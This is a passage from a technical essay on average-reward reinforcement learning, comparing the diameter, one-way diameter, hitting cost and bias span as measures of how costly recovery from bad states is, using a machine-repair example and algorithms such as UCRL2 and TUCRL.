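The jump occurs when the small change alters which sets of states the process can keep visiting forever, as Abbad and Filar (1991) explain in *Aggregation-Disaggregation Algorithm for E2-Singularly Perturbed Limiting Average Markov Control Problems*. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) notes that the average reward is continuous in the transition probabilities if every policy has only one such set under all the probabilities considered.

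The repair example shows both cases. Under "fast", the machine ends up in Broken permanently when ε is zero, whichever state it starts in. There is only one final set, and the average reward falls smoothly to 0 as ε approaches 0. Under "careful", Working and Broken are separate final sets when ε is zero, but Working is the only final set when ε is positive. The average reward therefore jumps only under "careful", where the average from Broken depends entirely on whether the machine is ever repaired.

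Discounted rewards show how long the horizon must be before the long-run average is a fair description. Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues (2016), in *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes*, use a series expansion due to Blackwell. For a given policy, the discounted reward multiplied by 1−γ, which turns it into an average per step, equals

g + (1−γ)·h + …

where g is the long-run average and h, the bias, is the total advantage or disadvantage of the starting state. For "careful" from Broken with million-step repairs, g is 0.9 and h is −900,000. At an effective horizon of 100 million steps, the first two terms give 0.891, which is right to three decimals. At 10,000 steps they give −89.1, although no reward is negative and the true value is about 0.009. Adding more terms does not help. On this machine the series converges only if 1−γ is less than about ε, which means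 that the effective horizon must be longer than D.

One can also let both quantities go to their limits together. Jaffuel and Oliu-Barton (2020), in *Occupation measures arising in finite stochastic games*, take a process with two states that switches with probability λ^a per step, where λ is 1−γ. The effective horizon is then 1/λ and the expected time to a switch is 1/λ^a. As λ goes to zero, they find three outcomes for the discounted share of time in the starting state:

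- If a is above 1, switching takes far longer than the horizon and the share tends to 1, as if there were no way out.
- If a is below 1 (but above 0), the process switches many times within the horizon and the share tends to 1/2.
- If a is exactly 1, the share tends to 2/3.

They call a = 1 the critical value, at which the perturbation and the discount rate are "of same order". So even in the limit, whether behaviour is trap-like or ordinary depends on the recovery time relative to the horizon, and knowing that ε is positive is not enough to tell which occurs.

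The right way to simplify a model with a tiny ε also depends on the horizon. Abbad and Filar consider systems made of nearly independent components that rare events connect, as in the management of hydroelectric dams. For the long-run average, they solve a "limit Markov control problem", in which each component settles into its own long-run behaviour and the rare events determine how much time the system spends in each component. This problem approximates all the versions with small ε, and it is entirely different from the MDP with ε = 0. Their assumptions do not quite cover the repair example, because "careful" never leads back to Broken, but the same reasoning gives the correct long-run average of 0.9. Over 10,000 steps, setting ε to zero is the accurate simplification, and it changes the expected reward by at most 50 points.

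Abbad and Filar remark that the distinction between regular and singular perturbations is not essential for anyone who does not take ε to zero. An owner deciding whether to risk a particular machine does not take that limit, because the machine has one value of ε and the decision depends on T/D.

The distinction between zero and positive ε is essential for theorems, because sublinear regret is about what happens as T grows on a fixed machine, and T eventually exceeds any finite D by any factor.

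The coupling argument also shows that any sublinear regret bound covering all the repairable machines and the harmless twin, which "fast" never breaks, must get worse as ε shrinks, whether through D or through some other measure of the reward lost during recovery. Suppose instead that a learner's expected regret were at most f(T) on all these machines, where f is sublinear and does not depend on ε. For any fixed T, as ε approaches zero, the learner's expected reward on the repairable machine approaches its expected reward on the irreparable one, while ρ* stays at 0.9. Its regret on the irreparable machine would therefore also be at most f(T), which is impossible because no learner has sublinear regret on both that machine and the twin.

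## Telling slow recovery from no recovery by experience

The learner does not know ε, so it cannot compare the recovery time with the number of steps left. While the machine is in Broken, the learner's only evidence about ε is the growing count of steps without a repair, which supports only weak conclusions.

### What a run of failures can establish

If every attempt succeeds with probability ε, then n attempts in a row all fail with probability (1−ε)^n. The 95 percent upper limit on ε is the value at which this probability drops to 0.05:

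ε ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from ln(0.05), which is about −3. A learner that has waited 10,000 steps without a repair can conclude that a repair takes at least about 3,300 steps on average. Showing that the average is more than a million steps requires about three million failures, or 35 days at one step a second. The learner has to make all of these attempts in Broken, because nothing that happens in Working depends on ε.

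This makes the test from the previous section hard to apply in time. A breakdown loses at least 90 percent of what a trap would only if recovery takes at least about 4.7 times as long as the learner has left. To establish this with 95 percent confidence, the learner must already have waited about fourteen times as long as it has left.

Failures also give only a lower limit on the recovery time, but evaluating a regret bound requires an upper limit on D. The first success provides one, because if the repair comes at attempt k, the learner can be 95 percent confident that the average number of attempts needed is below about 20·k. Until then, no number of failures rules out a longer recovery time or shows that recovery is possible. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes in a footnote that whether an MDP is communicating depends only on which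 transitions are possible, however small their probabilities. A learner that has seen only failures therefore cannot tell whether its MDP is communicating.

A learner with a prior distribution over ε can calculate the probability of recovery, but the result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose that 10,000 attempts have failed and 10,000 steps remain. If the prior is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of a repair in the remaining steps is about 50 percent. If the prior instead gives a probability of one half to ε being exactly zero and spreads the rest evenly, the chance is about 0.005 percent. Under the uniform prior, the expected recovery time is infinite after any number of failures, because very small values of ε, for which recovery takes extremely long, remain possible.

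Fruit and colleagues find a related problem in published guarantees for posterior sampling, a method in which the learner draws a model at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. The regret bounds grow with the largest bias span of any MDP the prior allows. In their example, a process switches between a state with reward 0 and a state with reward 1 with probability θ, and the span is 1/(2θ). Any smooth prior that allows θ to be arbitrarily close to zero makes the largest span infinite, so the bound is vacuous at every horizon.

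Sometimes the learner has to fall into the bad state many times to find out how to leave it. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (Tuynman, Degenne and Kaufmann, 2024) studies a learner that must name a policy whose average reward is within a chosen tolerance of the best. In its example, which has S states and A actions, only one state gives a reward, and the learner rarely falls out of it. Getting back requires one exact sequence of S−1 actions. A learner that knows the sequence gets back quickly, so the bias span is at most S, but one that doesn't know it can practise only after a fall. The expected number of steps before it can name a good policy is at least of order A^(S−1) divided by the tolerance, and with ten actions and seven states, A^(S−1) is a million.

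### Settling for less or trying again

A learner in Broken has nothing to decide, but suppose it could run the broken machine by hand for a modest reward instead of attempting a repair. This is essentially the choice in the earlier example by Fruit and colleagues. Call the two states in that example Start and Goal. In Start, "settle" gives a reward of 1/2, while "try" gives 0 and moves the learner to Goal with probability ε. Goal gives a reward of 1. Each ε from 0 to 1 defines a different MDP in this family, and the learner knows everything except ε.

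For every positive ε, the best policy is to keep trying, and the optimal average reward is 1. Reaching Goal takes 1/ε steps on average, and each step earns 1 less than the optimal average reward, so the diameter and the bias span are both 1/ε. At ε = 0, settling is best and the optimal average reward is 1/2. The diameter is then infinite, but the span is 1/2, which is the most a single step's reward can differ from the average.

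An impossibility lemma shows that no learner does well across the whole family. Fix any positive constants C₁, C₂, α and β. No learner meets both of the following conditions, even if it knows T in advance:

1. For every positive ε, expected regret is below T/6 at all horizons beyond some point, which comes after at most C₁·(1/ε)^α steps.
2. For ε = 0, expected regret is at most C₂·(ln T)^β at all sufficiently long horizons.

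The first condition requires the learner to stop losing a large share of the reward within a time polynomial in 1/ε. The second requires regret to grow logarithmically, or as a power of the logarithm, when there is nothing to find.

The proof uses the fact that all members of the family look identical until the first success. It is enough to consider deterministic learners, since a randomising learner amounts to a random choice among them. Let N be the number of times the learner plays "try" in T steps if every try fails. At ε = 0, each try loses 1/2, so regret is N/2.

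At a positive ε, all N tries fail with probability (1−ε)^N. If they do, the learner earns at most 1/2 per step where it could have earned 1, so its regret is at least T/2. For the member of the family with ε = 1/N, the probability that every try fails is above 1/3 when N is at least 10, so expected regret is at least T/6. The first condition allows this only while T is below C₁·N^α, so N must exceed (T/C₁)^(1/α). The second condition caps N at 2·C₂·(ln T)^β. Any positive power of T eventually exceeds any power of ln T, so no N satisfies both conditions when T is large.

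Over a horizon of T = 1,000,000 steps, a learner that tries about ln(T) times tries about 14 times, while one that tries √T times tries 1,000 times.

| Tries | Regret if ε = 0 | Chance of reaching Goal if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 63% |

Failing to reach Goal when ε is 0.001 loses about 500,000, so the second learner loses very little by comparison. But it must keep trying forever, and if ε is zero, its regret grows like √T. A learner with logarithmic regret at ε = 0 must have linear regret in some of the other cases for longer than any polynomial in 1/ε. Fruit and colleagues' advice to keep the finite-time guarantee suits this family particularly well because a failed try loses only half a point and leaves the learner where it was.

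Prior knowledge about ε removes the conflict. If the learner knows that the bias span is at most H, ε cannot be positive and below 1/H, so the learner can stop trying once the data rule out anything larger. SCAL, which takes H as an input, achieves logarithmic regret at ε = 0 this way, but it has no guarantee if ε is in fact positive and below 1/H. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) finds the same effect of prior knowledge in bandits whose arms have hidden states. Without it, any algorithm that learns consistently across the class must have regret that grows faster than ln(T), but a known limit on the span makes logarithmic regret possible.

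Zamir and colleagues show that not knowing the span increases regret at finite horizons too, since any algorithm without this knowledge must incur an initial regret of order span²·S·A in some MDP. Their argument also uses two MDPs that the learner cannot tell apart without long exploration. Exploring long enough to do well when the span is large increases the loss when it is small.

### An algorithm that provisionally rules transitions out

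Designers often include states that the learner can never reach. Fruit and colleagues give the example of the video game Breakout, in which a wall with a hole only in its middle is a valid picture but cannot arise from a complete wall. UCRL is optimistic about unvisited states, so it keeps trying to reach them, and its regret is linear. Deleting all unvisited states would not solve the problem, because the learner could then get stuck in a small part of the MDP and never discover the rest.

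Their algorithm, TUCRL (truncated UCRL), treats a never-observed transition as impossible for the time being. It works in episodes, as UCRL does, and takes these steps in each one:

1. It divides the states into those it has visited and those it has not.
2. For each action in a visited state, it computes the largest plausible probability of moving to an unvisited state. After N uses without such a move, this is (49/3)·ln(2SAt/δ)/(N−1), where t is the current step.
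3. It compares this figure with a threshold, (49/3)·ln(2SAt/δ)·√(SA/t), and sets the probability to zero if the figure is smaller. The logarithms cancel, so the rule is simply that N − 1 must exceed √(t/(SA)).
4. It finds the most favourable MDP that remains and follows the best policy for it. The episode ends when a count of uses has doubled, as in UCRL2, or when the learner reaches a new state.

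With two states and two actions, the cut-off at step one million is 500. If "try" has failed 600 times by then, TUCRL treats the transition as impossible and stops trying. But the cut-off grows with the step number t and passes 600 at about step 1.4 million. TUCRL then allows the transition again and tries for an episode. If the total number of tries doubles in that episode, TUCRL tries again only when t is about four times as large.

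This schedule eventually identifies the unreachable states correctly. Suppose t is large and the learner has used every action in the visited states often enough to pass the cut-off. The total probability of moving to an unvisited state in one step is then so small that reaching any of them would take longer than the longest journey between mutually reachable states. The unvisited states must therefore be unreachable.

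That longest journey is the communicating diameter, D_C, which is the ordinary diameter computed only over the communicating part of the MDP. With S_C the number of states in that part and Γ_C the largest number of next states for any action there, TUCRL's regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

D_C·√( Γ_C·S_C·A·T·ln(SAT/δ) ) + D_C²·S³·A·ln²(SAT/δ)

The second term covers an early phase in which regret may be linear. It is larger than the corresponding term for UCRL by a factor of about D_C·S because the learner does not know which states it can reach.

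In the settle-or-try family, D_C changes abruptly at ε = 0. If ε is zero, the communicating part is Start alone and the early phase is short. If ε is one in a million, D_C is a million, and with δ at 0.05 the constants in the proof allow the early phase to last about 2.4×10¹⁸ steps. The learner's experience is nearly the same in both cases for a very long time.

The proven bound is again pessimistic, but TUCRL is still slow because it rarely tries to reach Goal. By step t, it has tried between about √t/2 and √t times. It needs a million tries on average, so it typically reaches Goal after one to four trillion steps, or at least 30,000 years at one step a second. A learner that tried on every step would need a million steps on average, but would lose half a point per step if Goal were unreachable.

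TUCRL's guarantee also assumes that the learner starts in the communicating part. In MDPs with several separate regions, this means that the learner can return to the start state from every state it can reach. The assumption rules out entering a trap, from which the learner could not return. It even rules out the crated machine from the first section, and Fruit and colleagues list starting states of that kind as an open problem. They note that it holds in many standard benchmarks because these regularly reset the learner to a starting position.

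TUCRL therefore handles states that the learner cannot enter, but not states that it cannot leave. On the repair machine, it behaves like UCRL after the first breakdown, because the learner has then visited both Working and Broken and TUCRL no longer sets any probability to zero. This includes the probability of repair, however long the learner waits in Broken.

Fruit and colleagues tested TUCRL on the taxi problem, a standard benchmark in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Its 500 states combine every taxi position with every passenger position and destination, and 100 of them are unreachable from any permitted start. Over 20 runs, UCRL's average regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned a good policy. When Fruit and colleagues removed the 100 unreachable states, the two algorithms performed similarly. SCAL did better than TUCRL because it had prior knowledge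 of the span.

The experiment supports the explanation of why UCRL fails, but not the size of the guarantee, because Fruit and colleagues shrank the confidence intervals to 1 percent of their theoretical width. In a smaller three-state problem with one unreachable state, TUCRL's regret grew like √T, with jumps that became rarer over time. Each jump came from an episode spent looking for the unreachable state. When they made that state reachable, but only rarely, TUCRL did better than UCRL because the state was not worth reaching and TUCRL spent less time on it.

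### Estimating the diameter itself

A learner might instead try to measure the diameter D first and then decide how to proceed. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs*, use such a measurement in SAT-RL, an algorithm that accepts any policy whose average reward exceeds a chosen level. Regret counts only shortfalls below that level. If the best policy exceeds the level, SAT-RL's expected regret stays below a constant however long it runs. They assume that D is finite.

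SAT-RL begins by using every action in every state at least S + 1 times. If its estimated model then has an infinite diameter, it runs a procedure for estimating the true diameter until the model connects all states. On the repair machine with a target of 0.85, "careful" would meet the target from the first step, but SAT-RL breaks the machine because it needs three samples of each action in Broken. It then can't continue until it observes a repair, so it never gets past this stage if ε is zero. If repairs take a million steps, it eventually continues, but the constant bounding its regret contains D^(7/2), which is 10²¹.

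*A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) gives the estimation procedure. The procedure starts with a small guess W for the diameter D and collects enough data to estimate all transition probabilities with an error of about η/W, where η is the user's desired accuracy. It then computes the shortest plausible travel time between every pair of states. With high probability, none of these optimistic times exceeds D. If the longest is above W, the procedure doubles W and collects more data. Otherwise it stops and adds a margin to the longest time so that the result is at least D.

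With η at 1/2, the estimate lies between D and 3.75·D. The procedure takes on the order of D³·S²·A/η² steps, up to logarithmic factors, compared with D⁴·S⁴·A/η² for an earlier procedure that ran UCRL2 repeatedly. Estimating the probabilities to within 1/D takes about D² samples of each action, and reaching the right state for each sample can take D steps, which gives the factor of D³. For the machine with million-step repairs, the formula gives about 3×10¹⁹ steps even without the constants. UCRL2's regret bound falls below T after 4×10¹⁷ steps, so it becomes informative long before this procedure is guaranteed to finish.

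That figure is a worst case over all MDPs of the same size. Someone who already knows that only the machine's repair probability is uncertain could time ten repairs, which takes about ten million steps and estimates the average repair time to within about 30 percent. But they would still have to break the machine ten times, losing about 900,000 each time.

Hajiabolhassan and Ortner also calculate how accurate a model must be for its diameter to be a useful estimate of the true diameter, D. If the estimated probabilities for every action are within a total distance of 1/(9D − 3) of the true ones, the estimated model's diameter is at most 9D − 3. If D is a million, the error must be below about one in nine million to guarantee an estimate at most nine times too large.

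A learner can estimate the diameter in a time that depends only on D, S, A and the desired accuracy and confidence. The bias span is never larger than D, but Tuynman and colleagues prove that the time needed to estimate it has no comparable limit, even if the learner can request samples from any state without travelling there. Their example has three states and two policies with almost equal average rewards. The span is 1/2 if the first policy is slightly better, but it can be arbitrarily large if the second is, because following the second policy from a bad state involves a long wait. Estimating the span therefore requires deciding which policy is better, and the number of samples needed grows without limit as the difference between them shrinks. They recommend using an estimate of D as an upper limit on the span instead.

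When D may be infinite, no procedure is guaranteed to finish with an estimate. Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore have the user set a limit L on travel time. Their modified algorithm stops trying to reach states that appear to take longer than L, and L replaces D in its guarantee. About 3·L failed attempts at a single uncertain transition can show that it takes more than L steps on average, but no number of failures can show that a state is unreachable. Someone with 10,000 steps could set L at 1,000 and conclude after about 3,000 failures that the transition exceeds the limit.

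## Measuring the reward lost in recovery instead of the time

Even the exact diameter may be a poor guide to how much reward a mistake loses. Suppose the machine in the repair example takes two steps to repair on average (ε = 0.5, with no reward in Broken). A breakdown then loses about two points. But D is still 1,000, because "fast" takes 1,000 steps on average to break the machine. At that value, UCRL2's bound falls below T only after 8,600 years at one step a second.

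Here the diameter includes a trip that the learner never needs to make, and it counts every step equally, whatever reward the step earns. If the broken machine kept running at slightly reduced output, with r = 0.89 instead of 0, a million-step repair would lose much less reward, but D would still be a million. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the number of steps that recovery from a bad state may take, which is the diameter, from the regret during recovery, which depends on how much more reward a good state offers than a bad one.

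### States that are hard to reach and states that are hard to leave

A sturdy machine that breaks once in a million uses of "fast" and takes one step to repair has a diameter of a million, the same as the machine with million-step repairs. The diameter is large for the sturdy machine because Broken is hard to reach, and for the other because Broken is hard to leave. Playing "fast" forever on the sturdy machine loses about one point per million steps, while a single breakdown on the machine with slow repairs loses 900,000 points.

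For someone who knows the MDP, slow travel between two states matters only if the destination is better. In the settle-or-try example, the difficulty of reaching Goal, or equally of leaving Start, matters because Goal gives more reward than Start.

Fruit and colleagues showed with UCRL that an uninformed learner can also lose reward by repeatedly looking for worthless states that are hard to reach. A measure of an informed agent's losses can ignore these states, but a measure that bounds UCRL2's regret may have to include them.

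### The bias span

The bias function h gives the long-run advantage of starting in one state over another. In a weakly communicating MDP, it satisfies the optimality equation together with the optimal average reward ρ*:

h(s) + ρ* = max over a of [ r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a)·h(s′) ]

Adding the same constant to every h(s) leaves the equation true, so only differences between states matter. The largest such difference is the bias span:

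H = max over s of h(s) − min over s of h(s)

In the repair example, every action in Broken has the same effect, and the equation there becomes h(Broken) + ρ* = r + ε·h(Working) + (1−ε)·h(Broken). Solving it gives

h(Working) − h(Broken) = (ρ* − r)/ε

The span is the reward lost per step of repair, compared with the optimal average ρ*, times the average number of repair steps. When repairs take two steps and each step earns r = 0, ρ* is 0.998 and the span is about 2. When repairs take a million steps, the span is 900,000 if r is 0, but only 10,000 if r is 0.89.

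The bias function also gives each action's expected loss, which is the left-hand side minus the expression in square brackets. This loss is zero for the best action and positive for worse ones. If repairs take a million steps and r = 0, using "fast" once gains 0.1 immediately but has a 0.001 chance of losing 900,000, so its expected loss is 899.9. If r = 0.89, the expected loss is 9.9, even though breakdowns are just as likely and repairs take just as long.

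### What a fully informed agent loses

Adding up these losses over T steps, the bias terms of all the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

expected regret = expected total loss from actions + E[h(final state)] − h(starting state)

An agent that knows the MDP and always takes the best action has no loss from actions, so its expected regret is the difference in bias between its final and starting states, which is at most H. This sharpens the footnote by Jaksch and colleagues, in which the difference was of order D.

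If the agent starts in Broken with million-step repairs and r = 0, its expected regret is 900,000 times the probability that the repair comes within the horizon. Over a long horizon, this regret is nearly the whole span. An agent that knows T can play "fast" for the last 106 steps, but that saves only about five points. More generally, Bartlett and Tewari use the fact that, as the horizon grows, the difference between the highest expected total rewards from two starting states tends to the difference between the states' biases, as long as the MDP does not force periodic cycles.

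The span H therefore measures reward lost in recovery. A learner that makes one mistake and lands in the worst state collects about H less reward than one that starts in the best state, even if it learns everything about the MDP at that moment. No better algorithm or proof can remove this loss, whereas the diameter of the sturdy machine corresponds to no such loss.

The argument applies only when the horizon is long. With 10,000 steps left and r = 0, the informed agent in Broken loses 8,955, not 900,000. The horizon must be longer still in the three-state example by Tuynman and colleagues, where a tiny increase in one reward changes the optimal policy and can raise the span from 1/2 to 500,000. An agent that kept to the old policy would lose only about 1/2 in reward, plus T times a tiny difference in average reward. The large span is a realistic measure of the reward lost in recovery only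 once T is long enough for this difference to add up to a comparable amount.

### Two measures between the span and the diameter

Bartlett and Tewari define the one-way diameter, which counts only journeys to the state with the highest bias, s̄:

D_ow = max over s of [ min over policies π of E(steps from s to s̄ under π) ]

With two-step repairs, s̄ is Working and the one-way diameter is 2. The slow journey from Working to Broken no longer counts.

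Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, keep every pair of states but weight each step by the reward it forgoes. With rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum expected hitting cost is

κ = max over pairs s, s′ of [ min over policies π of E( Σ (1 − r_t) ) ]

where the sum runs over the steps before the first arrival in s′. Fruit (2019), in *Exploration–exploitation dilemma in Reinforcement Learning under various form of prior knowledge*, introduced the same quantity independently as the "travel-budget". With two-step repairs and r = 0, the journey from Broken to Working costs 2. The journey from Working to Broken takes 1,000 steps, but "fast" pays 1 at each of them, so it costs nothing and κ is 2.

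One inequality is enough to compare the span with both measures. By the optimality equation, the expression in square brackets is at most h(s) + ρ* for every action. Start in state x, follow any policy that reaches state y in finite expected time, and add up this inequality over the steps before arrival. The intermediate bias terms cancel again, and what remains is

h(y) − h(x) ≤ E( Σ (ρ* − r_t) )

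Fruit proves this and shows why the policy must reach the target state. In one example, the optimal policy stays forever in a state where the reward is exactly ρ*, so the sum is zero even though the state it never reaches has a higher bias.

Now let x be the worst state and y the best:

- Rewards are not negative, so the right-hand side is at most ρ* times the expected number of steps. With the fastest policy this is at most ρ*·D_ow, which gives H ≤ D_ow. The diameter takes the maximum over more journeys, so D_ow ≤ D.
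- Since ρ* is at most 1, the right-hand side is also at most E( Σ (1 − r_t) ). With the cheapest policy this gives H ≤ κ. No step can forgo more than 1, so κ ≤ D.

Neither intermediate measure is always smaller than the other. If "fast" gave a reward of 0.95 instead of 1 on the machine with two-step repairs, the journey from Working to Broken would lose 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 in reward. This would raise the hitting cost to 50, while the one-way diameter would stay at 2. Slow repairs with high rewards make the one-way diameter the larger of the two.

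| Average repair time | Reward in Broken | Diameter | One-way diameter | Hitting cost | Bias span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0 | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.89 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 110,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |

The four measures are nearly equal in the last row. When recovery is slow and earns no reward, changing the measure doesn't improve the bound, because the agent really does lose reward while recovering.

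In the middle row, the hitting cost is eleven times the span because a step in Broken forgoes 0.11 relative to the maximum reward of 1, but only 0.01 relative to ρ* = 0.9. Fruit explains why a bound for an optimistic learner uses the maximum. If even one action in one state is poorly explored, the learner's optimistic model can assign that action a reward of 1 and a transition straight back to the same state, which makes the optimal average reward in that model 1. UCRL2 therefore compares the broken machine with an average reward of 1 rather than the achievable 0.9.

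### A better guarantee for the same algorithm

D enters UCRL2's regret bound through the limit on how much the optimistic values of two states can differ. To obtain that limit, Jaksch and colleagues charge the full reward of 1 for every step of the journey between the states. Dai and Walter subtract what the learner earns along the way. If the true MDP is among the plausible ones, the optimistic model allows the same journey with the same rewards, so the values of any two states differ by at most κ. The rest of the proof stays as it was and gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

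regret(T) ≤ 34·max(1, κ)·S·√( A·T·ln(T/δ) )

The factor cannot drop below 1, because some errors in estimating rewards do not depend on travel between states. UCRL2 is unchanged and does not need D or κ as input.

The following table uses the same condition as before, with δ at 0.05.

| Average repair time | Reward in Broken | Old bound falls below T | New bound falls below T | New wait at one step a second |
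|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 0 | 2.7×10¹¹ steps | 6.0×10⁵ steps | 7 days |
| 10 steps | 0 | 2.7×10¹¹ steps | 1.8×10⁷ steps | 7 months |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.89 | 4.0×10¹⁷ steps | 4.4×10¹⁵ steps | 140 million years |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0 | 4.0×10¹⁷ steps | 4.0×10¹⁷ steps | 13 billion years |

The improvement is greatest where the diameter was large only because breakdowns are rare. With ten-step repairs, the new bound guarantees after about 90 years that UCRL2 loses less than a machine left on "careful", compared with 1.2 million years for the old bound. At a horizon of 10,000 steps, however, the new bound is still vacuous for every MDP with two states and two actions, because even with κ = 0 it falls below T only after about 137,000 steps.

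The third row makes the new bound look more useful than it is. Every reward on that machine is at least 0.89, so no learner can have a regret above 0.01·T, and the new bound falls below that only after about 5.4×10¹⁹ steps. Someone who knew in advance that rewards never fall below 0.89 could also get the same improvement without the hitting cost. Jaksch and colleagues note that their bound shrinks in proportion to the range of possible rewards. That range is 0.11 here, and 0.11 times a million is again 110,000.

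That shortcut fails if a low reward is available anywhere. If the machine has an off switch that gives a reward of 0 for one step in Working and has no other effect, rewards again range from 0 to 1. The hitting cost is still 110,000, because the machine can reach a repair without using the switch. Dai and Walter's result covers this case and requires no prior knowledge of the rewards.

### When the diameter is infinite

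Bartlett and Tewari give a two-state example in which the span is finite but the diameter is infinite. Every action in state 1 gives a reward of 1 − α. One action keeps the learner there, and the other moves it to state 2 with probability ε. State 2 gives a reward of 1 at every step and has no exit. The optimality equation holds with ρ* = 1, h(1) = −α/ε and h(2) = 0.

The span is therefore α/ε, the one-way diameter is 1/ε, and the diameter is infinite because no transition leads back to state 1. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.000001, the span is 10,000 and the one-way diameter is 1,000,000. Reducing α brings the span arbitrarily close to zero without changing the one-way diameter.

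The hitting cost is also α/ε. No policy gets from state 2 to state 1, but a learner that tries forever loses nothing, since it earns the maximum reward while trying. UCRL2 therefore has a regret guarantee on this MDP even though the diameter is infinite. Dai and Walter point out that the hitting cost can be finite when the diameter is infinite only if ρ* equals the maximum reward. In that case, an unreachable state cannot look better than what the learner already has.

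The crated machine does not meet this requirement because, once unpacked, it can never return to Crated. With million-step repairs, ρ* is only 0.9, so an endless attempt to return forgoes at least 0.1 reward per step on average, and the hitting cost is infinite. The bias span does not depend on being able to return, and it stays at 900,000 for r = 0 and 10,000 for r = 0.89.

Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, goes further and defines recovery itself in terms of rewards. Under this definition, an MDP is recoverable if the optimal average reward is the same from every state, whether or not the learner can return to the states it has left. Dai's example of a harmless irreversible change is mixing cream into coffee. On the repair machine, a breakdown with ε = 0 and r = 0.9 would be permanent but would not lower the achievable average. With r = 0.89, it would lower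 the average by 0.01, making Broken a mild trap.

This definition says nothing about speed. Every machine with a positive ε is recoverable, and the span then measures how expensive the recovery is.

### Whether the span is also the right measure of difficulty

The lower bound by Jaksch and colleagues grows with √D, but it doesn't show whether the diameter or the span makes learning harder. Their two-state building block has a span of D/8, so the two grow together. Fruit and colleagues make this point in a footnote. The lower bound doesn't cover MDPs like the sturdy machine, which has a large diameter and a tiny span.

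Zamir and colleagues list several algorithms whose regret is at most of order √(H·S·A·T), up to logarithms, once T is large enough. No algorithm can improve the dependence on H, because the lower-bound MDP has a span proportional to D. How large T must be depends in part on whether a learner can benefit from a small span without knowing the span.

Bartlett and Tewari also sketch a lower bound of order D_ow·√(S·A·T). Their example has a rewarding state that the learner leaves about once in D_ow² steps and regains in about D_ow steps, so its diameter is the square of its one-way diameter. This lower bound cannot be right as stated, because H is at most D_ow and the algorithms listed by Zamir and colleagues therefore achieve lower regret when D_ow and T are large. Bartlett and Tewari seem to miscount the tries. With the values they choose, finding the one good action takes on the order of T·D_ow²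 tries, and they count the loss from all of them although the learner has only T steps.

### Why redefining rewards does not make recovery cheap

Since the hitting cost depends on rewards, a designer might hope to lower it by choosing rewards that favour the same policies but guide the learner better. Potential-based reward shaping is a standard way to do this. The designer assigns a number φ(s) to each state and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

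r − φ(s) + φ(s′)

Along any path, the added terms cancel except at the two ends. Every policy's long-run average reward therefore stays the same, but moving towards states with a high φ loses less reward than before, and moving away from them loses more.

Dai and Walter prove that shaping can at most halve or double the hitting cost, under three conditions:

- κ is finite.
- ρ* is below the maximum reward.
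- The shaped rewards stay between 0 and the maximum.

For the pair of states where the journey loses the most reward, shaping reduces the loss in one direction by exactly as much as it increases the loss in the other. The round trip therefore still loses at least κ, and the worse direction loses at least κ/2. Applying the same argument to the reverse shaping shows that shaping can at most double κ.

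In the paper's two-state example, the agent forgoes 0.11 reward per step in one state and 0.10 in the other. A switch takes 20 steps on average, so it loses 2.2 in one direction and 2.0 in the other. Shaping makes both losses 2.1, which reduces the larger one by much less than the theorem allows. The reduction approaches one half only when switching in one direction loses almost no reward.

The repair machine with r = 0.89 appears to be such a case, because no reward is lost on the way to Broken. Halving κ would require φ(Working) to exceed φ(Broken) by 55,000. But "fast" would then have an average shaped reward of 1 − 0.001 × 55,000 = −54, far outside the permitted range. The difference in φ can be at most 1,000, which lowers the hitting cost from 110,000 to 109,000.

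The condition on ρ* also matters. In Bartlett and Tewari's example, where ρ* equals the maximum reward, setting φ(2) − φ(1) to α/ε raises the average reward for trying to leave state 1 to exactly 1. This reduces the hitting cost from α/ε to zero, although reaching state 2 takes as many steps as before. The round-trip argument does not apply because there is no way back from state 2 to state 1.

### What these measures leave out

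All four measures are worst cases over states. Suppose a machine normally repairs itself in two steps, but each use of "fast" also has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing damage that takes a million steps to repair. The rare damage adds only about 0.001 to the expected loss per use, so "fast" is still clearly the better policy. Someone who runs the machine for 10,000 steps has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing such damage. Yet the span rises from 2 to about 997,000, and the one-way diameter rises from 2 to about a million. The other two measures also include getting from Working to the rare damage. This takes about a billion steps, which is the new diameter. In that time the machine has about a million ordinary breakdowns and loses two points in each, so the hitting cost is about two million. A state that the learner never reaches can dominate these measures, which is why some researchers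 restrict the measure to a subset of states.

These measures are also expectations, so they don't show how much the loss varies. A repair that always takes exactly a million steps and one that succeeds with probability one in a million at each step give the same span of 900,000 when r is 0. Over a long horizon, the loss is 900,000 every time with the fixed repair, but with the random one it exceeds two million in about 11 percent of breakdowns. An owner who would go bankrupt after losing two million would survive a breakdown with the fixed repair but might not with the random one. Measures of tail risk, such as value at risk (a chosen percentile of the loss) and conditional value at risk (the average loss beyond that percentile), capture this difference. Dai regards robustness to bad luck as independent of recoverability, which concerns what the dynamics allow.

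The span and the hitting cost include only losses that appear in the reward function. If a broken machine earns a reward of 0.89 per step but also leaks oil into a river, the span is still 10,000 unless the reward function penalizes the leak. The diameter and the one-way diameter don't measure the oil damage either, but they do show that the leak could last for a million steps.

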